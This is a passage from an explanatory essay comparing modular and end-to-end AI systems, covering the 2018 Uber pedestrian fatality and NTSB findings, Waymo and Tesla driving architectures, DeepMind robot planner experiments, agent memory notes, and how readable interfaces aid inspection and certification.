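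The same paper reports that LeWAM's representations leave out visual features that don't affect how the task unfolds. This helps with control, since a block's colour rarely matters for pushing it. But if someone then asks what colour the block is, neither the world model nor the planner can recover the answer. In LeCun's full design, the configurator could set perception to keep the colour. A typical JEPA has only encoders and a predictor, so its results can't show whether a configurator would work.

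## Cars, robots and agents in use

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo running the company's experimental driving software, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and did not slow down for her.

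The software worked in stages. It first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. Finally, the software planned a path for the car. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the first two stages produced.

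| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
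| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

To work out where something is going, a system needs at least two positions and the time between them. A pedestrian who is 6 metres from the car's path, and was 7.5 metres from it a second ago, is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach it in 4 seconds. Whenever Uber's software relabelled the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and usually assumed that she was standing still.

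This was a failure of the interface between recognition and memory. The car tracked the woman until the crash, and her past positions were just as informative whether the software labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle. But the software's use of those positions depended on the label, which it kept changing.

The labels also caused problems when they stayed the same. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software did use her past positions, but only from the previous 0.3 seconds or less, and it combined them with an assumed goal of travelling along the lane. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

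The software finally detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The software was also designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to act, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

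NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The interface failure was therefore one of several factors that led to the collision.

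Uber kept the stages separate after the crash. It changed the software to keep using an object's past positions when the label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber reran the sensor data through the new software, it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had made many other changes too, so the rerun doesn't show how much the memory of past positions contributed. But it suggests that a system with separate stages could have avoided this crash.

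### Driving systems in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also began with many specialised parts. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), it had one model for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green, and it gradually moved to fewer, larger models. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further by developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

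Tesla gave up its modular software even though it was easier to debug. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explains in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that human values proved very hard to write as code. In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". One of his examples, reported by Teslarati, is judging whether an animal on the road intends to cross. If the planner receives only the animal's type, position and speed, it cannot use the animal's posture. End-to-end training uses driving errors to adjust what the early layers extract from the image, so the network can learn to keep information about posture if it improves the driving.

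Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, adds a commercial argument in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve sells its software to several carmakers, and he would rather share the cost of one general network across applications than build a separate network for each.

Waymo now trains the parts of its driving system together but keeps them distinct. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and reacts quickly. The second, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the model can signal that the car should turn around. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to plan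 the car's path.

The system's three parts exchange learned vectors, which can carry details that engineers did not think to specify. The system also produces a readable description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate validation layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce errors in the final output. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that a system can have modules and still be trained end-to-end.

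Waymo has also built EMMA, a research model that drives with a single network. It handled complex scenes well but was poor at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

The companies may differ less than their publicity suggests. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram of its network includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make its network easier to interpret and test, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. Both companies apparently want some of the benefits of a system with parts that people can interpret.

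### What safety records can show

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. Although these are the company's own figures, they are good evidence that a system with distinct parts can drive safely on public roads, but they don't show that it drives safely because its parts are distinct.

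Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Waymo told Axios that its models perceived the road far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. The difference in sensors alone could explain a gap in crash rates between the two fleets. The fleets also differ in where they drive, how much data their models were trained on and what checks their software has.

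Human supervision makes a comparison even harder. Tesla is trying to develop a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one, a strategy that Waymo calls a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. With driver assistance, a person may prevent a crash the software would have caused, or may stop paying attention and let it happen. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two collisions in which Fords using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The investigation provides independent evidence about the risks of combining software with an inattentive driver, but little about whether the software should have separate stages.

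The most relevant comparison may be Waymo's internal one. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its "safety bar". Waymo could presumably test both designs with the same sensors and data, which is not possible when comparing fleets. However, Thirumalai gave no figures, and Waymo benefits if regulators adopt standards that its rivals would struggle to meet.

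A fair test would give both designs the same sensors, maps, training data and computing power, then run them through the same simulated traffic. It would also include the same validation layer in both designs or leave it out of both. Otherwise, the benefit of checking the final path could be mistaken for a benefit of the architecture.

### Robots that plan and robots that act

Robotics researchers have run a closer version of this test, because they can switch off a robot's planner and leave the rest unchanged. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a robot controlled by two models. One plans the task, and the other, a vision-language-action model, turns images and an instruction into movements. If the robot is asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can check the weather forecast, infer that the traveller needs a rain jacket and send the action model an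 instruction to pack it. The action model then finds the jacket and moves the robot's arms.

Both models process camera images for their own tasks, so the boundary between them does not separate perception from reasoning. The planner sends the action model a sentence, then uses the images to assess when the action model has finished.

DeepMind tested this arrangement on eight long tasks, including tidying a desk back to a state the robot had to remember. The action model alone made at most 44% progress, even though it could reason in words before moving, while the two models together often reached nearly 80%. But the action model is smaller than the planner, and DeepMind designed it mainly for movement. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a more capable model rather than dividing the work.

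DeepMind also sorted the failures by cause, and compared its planner with a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same role.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Robotics planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model fails to do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The action model also failed less often with the better planner, even though it was the same in both systems. The better planner may have given it instructions that were easier to carry out. So even with a readable interface, engineers should sometimes improve a different part from the one that fails.

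Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison at Google DeepMind in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*. For each task, they tested the same action model alone, with a simple planner and with their best planning set-up. The real robot had to put each piece of fruit on a plate of the same colour.

| Set-up | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Real robot |
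|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action model alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planning set-up | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

In simulation, the best set-up received data on which objects were touching, which a real robot would not have. Without this data, the real robot still placed four times as many pieces of fruit as the action model alone, though the test was small, with 15 pieces. The simple planner gave no benefit on short tasks, which resemble the action model's training examples. Hu and colleagues concede that a perfect action model would need no planner, so separating the two may be useful mainly because current action models learn from short recordings.

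The robot's performance depended on both the information given to the planner and the action model's ability to follow instructions. Giving the planner a written description of the scene as well as the image improved its decisions, especially when it first drew boxes around the objects. Hu and colleagues trained a small version of the action model further on demonstrations from the same simulator they used for testing, and the complete robot did worse, probably because the action model could no longer handle reworded instructions. With another action model, training on a single instruction cut the robot's success rate from 73.3% to 32.0%. Developers can train one part separately, but doing so can damage its ability to work with the other.

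DeepMind kept the two roles in Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026. The action model can now control a humanoid's whole body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Other humanoids divide control of the body further. In *CLIFT* (2026), the action model moves the arms and hands but only sets a walking velocity and direction for the legs, and a separate controller keeps the robot balanced.

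Developers can also test the new planner with a person in place of the action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports tests in which someone operated the robot remotely while the planner gave the instructions. This is the counterpart of oracle perception, since a skilled operator removes most movement errors and leaves the planning errors. Hansen and Xu also report that the planner could identify which fifth of a task's progress a video frame showed 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A planner that misjudges progress may start the next step too soon.

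Movement also remains a limit, and better planning can do little about failures of physical control. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's figures for individual tasks. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It picked up objects from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%.

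### Agents that write notes to themselves

Software agents use language models to write programs or do research over many hours. When the context window fills up or the session ends, the model loses whatever is no longer in the window. Many agents therefore save notes in text files, which the surrounding software adds to the prompt the next time the agent runs.

This memory is unusually separate because a person can open the file, correct it, delete it or give it to a different model. But the agent has to select what to write down before it is clear what will be needed, like the describer who must report on a scene before anyone asks a question.

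Suppose an agent finds that the latest version of a software library makes a company's billing program round some payments incorrectly. It goes back to version 2.3 and writes, "Billing now uses version 2.3; all tests pass." A month later, someone asks the agent to update any outdated libraries. It reads the note, sees that version 2.3 is old and installs the latest version, which brings back the error. The note was accurate and the agent's reasoning was sensible, but the note left out the reason for the earlier decision, which had seemed too obvious to record.

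Repeated summarising makes such losses more likely. If an agent condenses its notes 20 times and each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping a given detail, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Summaries can also drop doubt. If an agent shortens "probably a network fault" to "network fault", it will then treat a guess as a fact.

Keeping the full record as well as the notes prevents permanent loss, because the agent can search the record later. But the agent in the example had no reason to search for a warning about the library. A short pointer in the notes, such as "don't upgrade; see the March billing log", would help more than a full record that the agent never searches.

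Memory outside the model can still be very useful, as the large gains on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed. Hu and colleagues found that in robots, its usefulness depended on what it contained. Giving the planner more of the history of the current attempt made little difference, and summarising that history had no effect or made performance worse. Summaries of what had worked in ten earlier attempts at the same task did help. The robot could always see the whole table, so it didn't need to remember much of the current attempt, but the camera couldn't show it which instructions the action model tended to carry out successfully. A software agent usually can't see its past work so easily, so these results may underestimate how much it needs a detailed record.

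### Inspection and certification

A person can read an agent's notes, a planner's instructions or a car's list of objects, which is a reason to separate parts even when a single network would perform equally well. Understanding AI points out that Waymo's engineers can test whether the sensor module finds every object in a scene they already know, without waiting for a missed object to cause a bad turn.

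Readable interfaces also help to locate a fault after an accident. Uber's software had recorded each label and predicted path, so NTSB could tell that the software had stopped using the pedestrian's past positions. If an end-to-end network had recorded only its video and steering commands, investigators could still have rerun it with altered images to see what changed its behaviour, but they would have needed many experiments to establish what Uber's records showed directly. Investigators may not always have such records. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the lack of any requirement to record how automated driving systems operate as one of the safety problems NTSB found.

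But a readable output is a reliable guide to a decision only if the system uses it. Waymo's planner receives learned vectors as well as a list of objects, so it could respond to something that appears only in the vectors. An auditor who reads the list is like a neuroscientist who has decoded a signal from a brain area without knowing whether the animal uses it. Engineers could test this by removing a pedestrian from the list, leaving the vectors unchanged and checking whether the car still plans to stop. If it does, the list does not fully explain the car's behaviour.

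A planner that can only send sentences to an action model is easier to audit in this respect, because an overseer can read everything it sends. But it can't send anything hard to put into a sentence, such as exactly how a crumpled shirt is lying. DeepMind's robots partly avoid this problem because the action model has its own view of the scene. That view affects its movements in ways the sentence doesn't reveal, so the overseer can audit the plan more fully than the action.

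Separation can also provide a second chance to catch a mistake. The chance that a driving system and a safety check both miss a hazard is

P(both miss) = P(driver misses) × P(check misses, given that the driver has missed).

Suppose the driving system misses one hazard in 1,000 and the check misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one hazard in 100,000. But if the check relies on the driving system's list of objects, it will miss every hazard that the list omits. Waymo's validation layer uses the readable objects that the driving model produces, so it is probably better at detecting a dangerous path around a pedestrian on the list than at detecting one who is missing from it.

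Uber's car had a more independent check available in Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. In a later reconstruction with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing, it changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

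A separate check is also easier to certify than a large network. An engineer can specify what a braking system must do, such as stop for an adult crossing the road when the car is travelling at given speeds, and test it at those speeds. No one can write a complete specification for driving, which is why Tesla and Waymo both learn so much of it from data. A regulator could therefore certify a simple check and accept a less transparent network to drive the car, as long as the check can detect hazards independently of the network and has the authority to stop the car.
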